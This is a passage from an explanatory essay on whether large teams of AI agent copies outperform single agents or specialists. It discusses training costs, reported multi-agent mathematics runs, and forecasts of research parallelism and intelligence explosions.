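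Specialising also helped in earlier tests, where a model trained on only twelve of the jobs did better on those twelve than the model trained on all hundred. Robots may gain more from specialising than language models do, because each job requires its own precise movements, and a small error in how the gripper closes can ruin an attempt.

The same project also suggests that broad training helps specialists. When the developers trained a model for twelve jobs from a general vision and language model, it succeeded in 13.3% of its attempts. When they started from a model that had already learned to control the robot in all hundred jobs, the success rate was 39.7%. The second model had more training in total, so breadth can't explain the whole difference. Still, the best specialists in this project started as generalists, and the developers propose distilling them back into one model.

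### What it costs to teach a copy

Published training recipes let us estimate the one-time amount of training needed to teach a skill. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics round, each training step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. Their 8-billion-weight models reached about 90% on a competition test within 500 steps. At roughly 16,000 tokens per attempt, 500 steps amount to about 8 billion tokens of practice.

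For comparison, a 900-page safety file contains about 450,000 tokens if each page has 500. A copy could read it some 18,000 times before it had processed as many tokens as the mathematics round. The difference in computation is even larger, because writing a token takes more computation than reading one, and training also has to update the weights. The mathematics practice improved the model's reasoning, while the file supplies facts. But an operator who only needs a copy to know one plant's safety rules has a strong reason to give it the document instead of training it.

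Training a model takes far fewer answers when a teacher already exists. Yang, Liu and colleagues report 52 steps of distillation with 512 answers each, or about 27,000 in all. The mathematics round used about half a million attempts over 500 steps. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

The computing needed for training varies even more outside language. Davtyan and colleagues trained their four small vision networks in about six hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). For the household robot, the last of three training stages was to run for 500,000 steps on 64 GPUs, which would take about three and a half days at the processing speed its developers report.

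Small add-ons can be very effective and require few resources. After a real robot making coffee had failed to grasp a filter, its usual model recovered and put the filter on the cup in 14 of 100 attempts. With an add-on of about 860,000 weights, it did so in 94. The original weights stayed frozen, so training the add-on could not erase the robot's other skills. However, the add-on also received a longer record of the failed attempt, which may explain part of the improvement.

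This robot also shows the current limits of learning on the job. All its weights, including those in the add-on, stay fixed while it works. It adapts by reading a record of recent events and new instructions from a second model, and it clears that record at the end of each simulated task. To make a lesson permanent, engineers have to collect the experience and train the robot on it later, with the usual risk that it forgets earlier training. A factory copy that learns that a supplier delivers late would likewise have to keep that fact in its context window or notes until someone trained it into the weights.

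### A team for learning and one model for working

Merging partly removes the need to choose between a team and a single system. With distillation, twelve copies could study the factory's twelve fields at the same time and pass what they had learned to a single model. The operator would get the single generalist that Byrnes preferred almost as soon as a team of specialists, because distillation would be the only extra step. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on this kind of merging.

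The published recipes support this plan for skills that a checker can score, such as mathematics and programming, but they are much weaker evidence about large bodies of facts. Over the five rounds of Wang and colleagues' training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 83.0 to 83.7. The later NVIDIA model achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved more contest programming problems than Qwen3.5, a model of similar size (87.2% against 74.6%). On a harder knowledge test, it scored lower than Qwen3.5 (79.8% against 85.3%). Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest remedying this with stronger pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model is trained on text about every subject.

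Developers mix the subjects in that first stage, so there are no separate specialists to merge, and the model doesn't learn the subjects in a sequence that could make it forget earlier ones. Merging also can't supply what the copies find out only once the factory is running.

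## Reports from large agent teams in use

AI companies have run much larger teams, on harder work, than anyone has tested in a controlled experiment. Their reports cover teams from a handful of agents in 2025 to about 10,000 in 2026. In most cases the company wanted to get a job done and had no reason to run a single agent for comparison.

### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the research feature of its Claude models. A lead agent plans a search, typically starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and writes an answer from their results. On an internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic gave neither score, so the rise could have been from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%.

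The team probably used far more tokens too. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's use. Anthropic wrote that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%, which leaves at most 5% for everything else, including any benefit of teamwork beyond the extra tokens and tool calls. But this is only a correlation, and it doesn't establish that one agent would have done as well with as many tokens.

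One agent has difficulty using that many tokens on a broad search, because everything it reads goes into the same context window. In this system the window held 200,000 tokens, and anything beyond that was cut off. If five subagents each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return 2,000 tokens of findings, they read 750,000 tokens in total, but the lead reads only 10,000. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead could divide the companies among subagents, and it lost little by seeing only their summaries because it needed only the names. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

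Anthropic thought teams were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or many parts depend on each other, such as most coding. It added that its models were not yet good at delegating. Early versions of its system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only brief instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer and clear limits on its task.

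Coding soon became less of an exception. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen instances of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the 100,000-line compiler can compile the core of the Linux operating system.

The research system was a team of generalists. Anthropic calls the subagents specialised, but they differed in their tasks and in what they had read, and had not been trained in separate fields. The lead also ran on a different model from the subagents, so the team was not strictly made up of copies of one AI.

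### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents' version is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, and the agents used about 6 billion output tokens (the tokens a model writes) to produce it.

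Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University group that built the platform Anthropic then adopted, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. To succeed, the model needed a better shared record, not new mathematical training. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code.

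Prove2Me kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it follows from. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts still needed a proof. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, which agents could search to find results to reuse. The platform stored statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could use a theorem without reading its proof, and many agents could work without editing the same file.

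This arrangement removes much of the waiting that limits a team when one step depends on another. In Lean, an agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements it depends on, while other agents are still trying to prove them. When the last open statement in the Fermat project was proved, all the results that depended on it were complete within seconds.

If a statement is false, the work built on it is useless. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma because it had argued a case in words instead of calculating it. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma. Few parts of a chemical factory plan can be stated exactly enough, or checked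 easily enough, for one copy to build safely on a part that another copy hasn't finished.

The agents were poor at estimating how long a job would take, which makes work harder to assign. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step marked "weeks" in just over two hours. It attributed this mainly to a proof it had written earlier, which already contained the hard part in another form. So a copy may be better suited to a job because of the work it has already done, even when all the copies started out the same.

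The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, but they occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for a particular theorem soon. A commenter on Hacker News estimated the cost at about $300,000, based on 6 billion output tokens at $50 per million. The estimate excludes the tokens the agents read, and Anthropic's own costs may differ from its prices.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

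Two months later Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. One agent led, with instructions to divide up the problem, and the other 999 helped it. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them, using instead a shared store for finished code and an ordinary database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded completed work.

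Hardware limits caused some of the failures before the full run. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the full run, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

The improvement over September can't be credited to the larger team, because the model was also newer and the agents started with much more help. Choosing good milestones is a large part of dividing the work, and the agents were given a list of 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run.

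Still, the two runs are evidence against a very pessimistic view of coordination overhead. Kim and colleagues' estimate implies that a team ten times as large would need 50 times as many turns. Here the team grew at least tenfold, yet its total token output fell by two-thirds. A better model and a head start may explain the fall, but coordination overhead clearly hadn't overwhelmed the work. However, the thousand agents together wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the dozens in the earlier run, so each agent wrote much less. They may have spent more time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their proofs.

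Both runs used teams of generalists. The agents in each run used the same general model, and any expertise they developed came from the parts of the proof they happened to work on.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can at some point reach unlimited speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once, using an unreleased model, found a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while a smooth force acts on the fluid. They reached the answer 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

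OpenAI began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, agents had to prove that the flow stays smooth in two versions and find a case in which it breaks down in two others. A separate group of nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a case of breakdown in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point.

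OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed them on in new prompts. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The successful group had received ideas this way, so it had not worked in isolation.

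This was a team of generalists that combined parallel attempts with cooperation. The groups worked on different versions of the problem and took different approaches, but OpenAI describes no separate training and no fixed roles within a group. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, or about 270 each if 10,000 agents sent them all. A team of that size contains nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, the great majority of pairs never communicated directly. In this way, a very large team can avoid the growth in communication channels that Brooks described.

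OpenAI's executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The cost of running the unreleased model could be quite different.

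### Provers and reviewers on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, including many quadratic fields. Mathematicians measure the failure with a class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different class groups occur. In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one of their predictions, that the class group of an imaginary quadratic field has, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity.

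The work came from Cogentic, a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, describes how the team is organised. In each round, an orchestrator splits the problem into several directions, which independent provers explore in parallel. Two sets of reviewers then look for errors in the drafts. One set examines each draft separately, while the other compares all the drafts from a round for mistakes they share. Both assume every step is wrong and every citation is false until shown otherwise.

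If a lemma from a rejected draft passes a second check, it goes into a permanent record that later provers can use, which also lists dead ends. A strict reviewer therefore does less harm here than in the three-agent mathematics team. The orchestrator assigns resources and finds gaps, but it may not offer mathematical opinions or favour a route.

The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average size to grow roughly as the fourth root of the range of fields considered. Cogentic reduced this bound first to a power of a logarithm and then to a constant. The researchers encouraged it to aim for the exact value, and it showed that the average was greater than 1 before proving that it was 2. Carlo Pagano, the mathematician on the project, then drew a more general method from the proof and gave it to the agents. With this method, Cogentic proved a further result about divisibility by three,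 and a separate system called Aletheia2 improved a bound for the case of seven.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes the discovery as the system's work under Pagano's guidance. 新智元 reports that he understood the central idea only after the agents had finished the main proof. Either way, some of the later results depended on a person reading the whole argument and seeing what it had in common with other problems.

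Cogentic was a team of generalists with assigned roles. Neither account mentions provers and reviewers trained on different material, and neither gives the number of agents, the running time or the cost.

### Copies with the same idea

Identical copies can waste effort by doing the same work, as Anthropic's early research agents and first Fermat teams did. In both cases the remedy was to say clearly who was doing what. Duplicated work is easy to spot once the agents share a record of their work.

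Shared mistakes are harder to find. The timeline of the Fermat run contains the same slip twice on the last day. An agent cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation, where the cancellation isn't valid, and noticed in time. Later, an agent discovered that it had approved a statement because of the same kind of false step. Anthropic removed the agents' names, so this may have been one agent both times. But a different agent with the same weights raised the objection that exposed the second error, so a copy with a different context can catch some of another copy's mistakes.

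Google DeepMind evidently expected the problem, since it assigned one set of reviewers to find errors common to several drafts. OpenAI instead kept its groups apart for a while before passing ideas between them. Neither company has published a run without these precautions, so their value is unknown. Park and colleagues also told the agents in their smaller controlled tests to start with different approaches.

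### The missing single run

The reports are good evidence that large teams can finish this kind of work. They don't show that a single agent with the same resources would have failed, because neither Anthropic's account of the September run nor OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work describes one that received the team's whole token budget.

A practical reason for this is that a model writes one token after another, so a single agent needs a very long time to use as many tokens as a large team uses in days. The last column of the table assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens a second without pausing.

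| Job | Agents | Time the team took | Output tokens | Time one agent would need to write as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | 1.9 years |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion | 7.6 months |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 41 years |

At that speed, a single agent could not yet have finished even the shortest job. The figures also overstate how many tokens one agent would need, because it wouldn't write messages to other agents or prove a lemma that another agent had already proved. How many it would save is unknown. If it needed only a tenth of the tokens, the November proof would take it about three weeks, and a buyer who could wait might prefer that.

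A single agent would also have to work from notes, because two billion tokens would fill a million-token context window 2,000 times. Each new session would start from a summary and have to find out what earlier sessions had proved, which is much the same problem a team has. Anthropic credits Prove2Me's graph with reducing the effects of failing memory as well as letting agents work in parallel. Some of the platform's benefits would therefore extend to a single agent, and the failure of the early teams without it isn't evidence for either arrangement.

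A smaller test would be feasible. The November run averaged about 33 million output tokens for each of its 60 statements, and one agent could write that many tokens in about four days. Researchers could give a single agent one of the milestones, with Prove2Me and 33 million tokens, and give teams of ten and a hundred agents the same total. If the single agent proved as many milestones as the teams, speed would be the only remaining reason to use teams for such work.

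The nearest comparisons are much looser. In a small experiment that Anthropic mentions, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. So not every major theorem requires a thousand agents, but this experiment still used a team, and the theorem was different.

Shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's full solution used a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. Their result suggests that finding this method didn't require 10,000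 agents. But they had solved a different problem, and what two expert mathematicians can do is weak evidence of what one AI agent could do.

*The swarm that designs itself*, by the AI software company Doubleword, compares one Claude Opus agent side by side with a swarm on a more ordinary job, a security audit of the company's own code. It concludes that a swarm can beat a single agent on both cost and output when the work is wide and splits easily. However, the code came to 2.4 million tokens, the single agent's context window held 1 million, and Doubleword did not divide the files into batches before telling the agent to audit them all. The test therefore shows the advantage of reading the code in parts. A single agent that worked through the files in batches and kept notes would have been a stronger baseline.

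### How many attempts failed

Companies also choose which runs to describe. Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. Solving seven would be much more impressive if the teams had tried eight problems than if they had tried eight hundred. Similarly, if a company runs mostly teams and publishes only its successes, teams will account for most of the published successes even if they are no better than single agents.

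Few reports give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system tried 700 open problems and solved four on its own, a success rate of about 0.6%.

OpenAI reports that its agents used 300 billion output tokens, 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The only solution it reports from that other work is for the Euler equations. The other attempts aren't clear failures of large teams, because OpenAI took agents off the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked more promising.

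## What forecasters assume about many copies

Forecasters of AI progress have to estimate how much a large number of copies can achieve together. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company could run millions of them, and their discoveries would make the next systems better or cheaper to run. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion. How likely this is depends partly on whether a million copies do a million times as much research as one, or only a thousand times as much.

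### The exponent λ

Many models of research use the formula

effective researchers = N^λ

where N is the number of researchers working in parallel. (This λ is unrelated to the coordination cost in Becker and Murphy's formula.) If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the research. A value below 1 stands for work that two people both do, and for work that has to wait for something else. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, the effective number is the square root of the actual number, so 10,000 copies achieve as much as 100 researchers who never duplicate or hold up each other's work. Doubling the copies then adds only 41%.

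| Copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 100 | 251 | 631 |
| 1 billion | 4,000 | 32,000 | 251,000 | 2 million |

The choice among these values matters little with ten copies, but with a billion, the highest gives 500 times as much research as the lowest. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula also sets no limit on how fast research can go as copies are added.

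### Numbers against speed

One of the most explicit of these models comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no new chips, so all further progress comes from better software.

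They set λ at 0.6. They also use a second exponent, α = 0.5, because research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on thought. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up progress by 30^(λα) = 30^0.3, or 2.8 times. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, because faster thinking doesn't make researchers interfere with one another's work. Together, the two changes speed up progress about 15 times. By the same formula, it would take about 290 copies to match one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast. In this model, an operator who can choose between a faster system and more copies gains much more from speed.

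The limit on experiments also reduces what the 10,000 copies can do. With λ = 0.5 they count as 100 researchers, and if α is also 0.5, they make software progress only 10 times as fast.

Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert that average to a factor of 10 for software alone, which is not far from the formula's 15. Their forecast uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

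After this initial jump, progress can either keep accelerating or slow down. In the model this depends on

r = λα/β

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their median values give 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. The table shows what happens if λ changes and the other two values stay the same.

| λ | Speed-up from 30 copies | Speed-up from 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast | r | Progress afterwards |
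|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 11 | 0.8 | Slows down |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 13 | 1.0 | Stays at the new pace |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 15 | 1.2 | Accelerates |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 1.4 | Accelerates |

On this calculation, λ is more than uncertain enough to allow either an explosion or a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden have a good reason for not varying λ this way, because they estimate r directly from history. In computer vision, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this figure because better software also makes each system more capable, and lower it because the supply of chips is fixed and improvements run out, which gives 1.2. Adding researchers already made each one less productive in the past, so the estimate includes that loss. If λ is lower than Davidson and Houlden think, β must be lower too, and r doesn't change.

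In that case λ affects only how sharply progress accelerates. With r at 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after between five and six doublings of software if λ is 0.6, and after about eleven if λ is 0.3. Overall, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will happen in a year or less, and a 20% chance that ten years of progress will. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

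Davidson and Houlden's model cannot represent what the copies know. They say that software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies, so they count greater ability as a larger number of copies. A team of specialists and a team of generalists of the same size are therefore identical in the model, unless they have different values of λ.

### Is there a ceiling?

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for teams of AI agents at about 0.5 to 0.7, based on his finding that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, and the team could in theory finish in half the time.

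Ord's range includes the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use. He had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that the returns could rise as engineers work out how to coordinate agents.

A value measured on small teams may not hold for a million copies. Trammell (2026), the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at any given time. The paper's example is a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard models imply that a large enough team could double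 it in that time.

Trammell therefore adds a separate quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Suppose present methods can use at most 1,000 copies. In a model with λ = 0.5, increasing the number to 100,000 would multiply research by ten, but in Trammell's account the extra 99,000 would add nothing until the methods improved.

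| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| More slowly than that, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of organising them. Past data therefore contain little information about what happens when researchers are abundant, which weakens the historical argument for r. He also expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over, since new copies can start with the same weights and context and don't need years of training. The Fermat project shows how much better methods can help, since its first teams lost track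 of their work and later ones succeeded with a shared record. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts a further improvement as agents learn teamwork in training instead of relying on elaborate prompts.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Trammell suggests testing when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same fixed time to work on it. Most controlled experiments so far have used five agents or fewer.

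Trammell separates the number of copies from the ability to use them, but he doesn't include specialisation in either. He comes closest in a remark on diversity, where he notes that copies of one model share the same biases and suspects that Einstein and Bohr together advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Such variety would be a reason to have copies study different subjects even if every copy could learn them all. It would also raise λ, since copies that think differently are less likely to duplicate work.

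According to Trammell, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead gives separate roles in its model to the number of systems and to each system's "research taste", or judgement about research. Taste measures how good each copy is, but two copies with equally good taste may know the same things or quite different ones.

### A firm run by one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company in which λ would be very high. Copies of the chief executive manage every product and review every piece of code. A central version, called "mega-Sundar" after Google's Sundar Pichai, continually sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. The copies communicate through the numbers inside their networks instead of words, so they almost never misunderstand each other. Patel says he is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such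 firms will work.

Even if the copies shared everything, they would avoid only one of the losses that λ stands for. They would no longer duplicate work by accident, but they would still have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next. Patel himself suggests that firms might prefer to keep the bottleneck, because having to put an idea into a few words forces the sender to work out what matters.

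Patel's firm also only partly supports the case for the generalist, because he expects the copies to specialise in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which take up a lot of a model's capacity, while sharing much the same facts. Llama-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, already stores more information about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert, he writes. If a human-level system has over a trillion weights, most known facts would take up less than 1% of it. This is persuasive for common knowledge, but someone designing a chemical factory needs to know much more than a non-expert. The training evidence also gives mega-Sundar only limited support, because developers combine specialists in planned stages of training, not continually while the specialists work.

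*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* suggests that all intelligence may end up in one system. It appeals to mathematical ideals such as Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that combines every possible predictor and does almost as well as the best of them. On this view, a single AI would need no prices, contracts or property, so economists need to explain why AI systems would stay separate enough to trade.

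Solomonoff induction sets no limit on computation, and no computer can carry it out. A practical version that ran every specialist on every question would need as much computation as all of them combined. If the system instead chose which specialists to run, it would need a way to identify which ones suited each question, and it would look a lot like a team with an orchestrator. The system would still have to coordinate its parts, even if we called it one mind. One commenter similarly described the brain as a large network whose parts pursue different aims, and said it would be surprising if nothing like trade went on inside it.

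Other commenters doubted that copies would stay compatible. If each copy updates its weights as it works, the copies become different, and a change that helps one may not help another. The only safe way to pass on a skill might then be to clone the whole copy that has it, which would lose whatever the others had learned. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, another LessWrong post, claims that an operator can apply any fine-tuning to every copy of a model. A reader replied that this works for one improvement but probably not for a million. Each round of fine-tuning slightly harms other skills, the reader argued, so nobody could merge a million separately trained copies into one model of the same size that did every task as well as the copy trained for it.

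In the comments, one participant expected a single model that could learn any job quickly, but not one that knew every job at once, because important new contexts would appear at least as fast as a model could absorb them. The essayist disagreed, thinking that the contexts that matter in real jobs were few and easy to summarise. Neither had measurements. The evidence on training supports the essayist's view for widely used skills, and the participant's for recent events at a particular workplace.

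### Many small models

Eric Drexler, who proposed in 2019 that general intelligence might consist of many coordinated AI services, thinks one model for everything would cost too much. His argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* starts from the compute needed for training, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A larger model also needs proportionally more tokens, so a model with ten times as many weights takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

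| Models trained on the same computing budget | Weights in each | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

For the same training budget, the smaller models can together hold 10 or 100 times as much information as a large model, and each produces 10 or 100 times as much output per dollar. Drexler expects large models to remain in use as orchestrators that understand the whole task and delegate the details to specialists, which would make being a generalist one speciality among many.

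These totals overstate the specialists' combined knowledge, because every specialist needs some of the same groundwork, such as language, arithmetic and basic reasoning. Suppose this takes up 40 billion weights. A hundred models of 50 billion would then have 10 billion each for their own field. Together they would hold about a trillion weights of different knowledge, which is twice what the single model holds rather than ten times. Models of 5 billion would be too small to hold the groundwork. If the groundwork took only 4 billion weights, 10,000 models of 5 billion would still hold about twenty times as much as the single model. Drexler's case therefore depends on how small a model can be and still reason well enough to use its specialist knowledge. He points to capable models with 8 to 32 billion weights, but the best specialists in the training studies usually started from broadly trained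 models.

His argument is also about different models, not copies. Like Babbage's, it explains why a firm would avoid paying for a large mind to do small jobs. An operator who has already trained the large model would save nothing on training by using smaller models, but would still save money each time they ran.

### A sceptic on swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks forecasters expect far too much from increasing the number of agents. He accepts that more agents solve more problems in less time, but argues that they do much less to help a system solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. These gains are far smaller than those in models that predict an intelligence explosion, and the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates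 both to a billion agents.

Ord's λ measures how much work many copies do, while Naam's flat curves measure how well they score on hard problems, so both could be right. Suppose a single agent scores 10 points higher on hard problems when it uses ten times as many tokens. If λ is 0.6, ten agents do as much as one agent with four times the tokens, which adds 6 points. A hundred agents add 12 points, and a million add 36. The million agents do as much work as 4,000 would with no loss from working in parallel, yet their score rises by only 6 points for each tenfold increase in their number. The amount of work is the better measure if progress in AI comes mostly from a great deal of ordinary engineering, and Naam's is better if it depends on a few ideas that nobody has been able to reach.

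Naam also cites figures on OpenAI's own research, which he discusses in an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That implies an exponent of about 0.1, compared with the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden get by multiplying λ and α. The comparison is rough, because more tokens per researcher isn't the same as more copies, and researchers could learn more from better-chosen experiments without running more of them. But it supports the idea that experiments hold back research more than a shortage of thinking does. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback from better software to faster research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to r, then r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, below the lowest value Davidson and Houlden consider,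 0.4.

Naam's doubts about hard problems look weaker after the Navier–Stokes and Cohen–Lenstra results, which both came from teams. But neither company published a single-agent run for comparison, and both used unreleased models, so the results don't show how much the number of copies contributed. Naam limits his claim to copies of today's models and accepts that better ways of dividing problems would change his conclusion. Trammell also identified how well problems can be divided as an unknown.

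The economist Noah Smith, who published both posts on his blog, replied that the argument may not matter much, because the models keep improving at an impressive rate with or without swarms. In November, Smith (2026) added in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he increasingly doubted that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to discuss in debates on AI safety. Smith's response doesn't address Naam's evidence on swarms, but it does explain why someone could accept all of that evidence and still expect AI to advance quickly.

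### How long retraining would delay things

Byrnes imagined a delay of a couple of years while copies learned new fields, and his opponent thought retraining would add noticeably to the wait. In the discussion of the left-brain essay, its author estimated that people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years. Part of that time goes on the general skills of the profession, which an AI would already have, and the rest on learning about particular colleagues, customers and what they want. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI thinks 30 times as fast as a person. A system that also learned 30 times as fast would need about one to five weeks, even if it had to learn the general skills too.

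Drexler says that updating specialised models takes months. He expects this to fall to days, and possibly to hours where the results are easy to score and the risks are low.

Davidson and Houlden tested a related delay, the time needed to train each new generation of AI from scratch. In this version of their model, training has to get faster whenever software progress does, which uses up some of the gains. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of fitting in ten years was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The chances didn't fall, because retraining slows both the acceleration and the later slowdown. The test leaves out the time copies would need to learn a new profession, but it suggests that a delay matters little if it shrinks as everything else speeds up.

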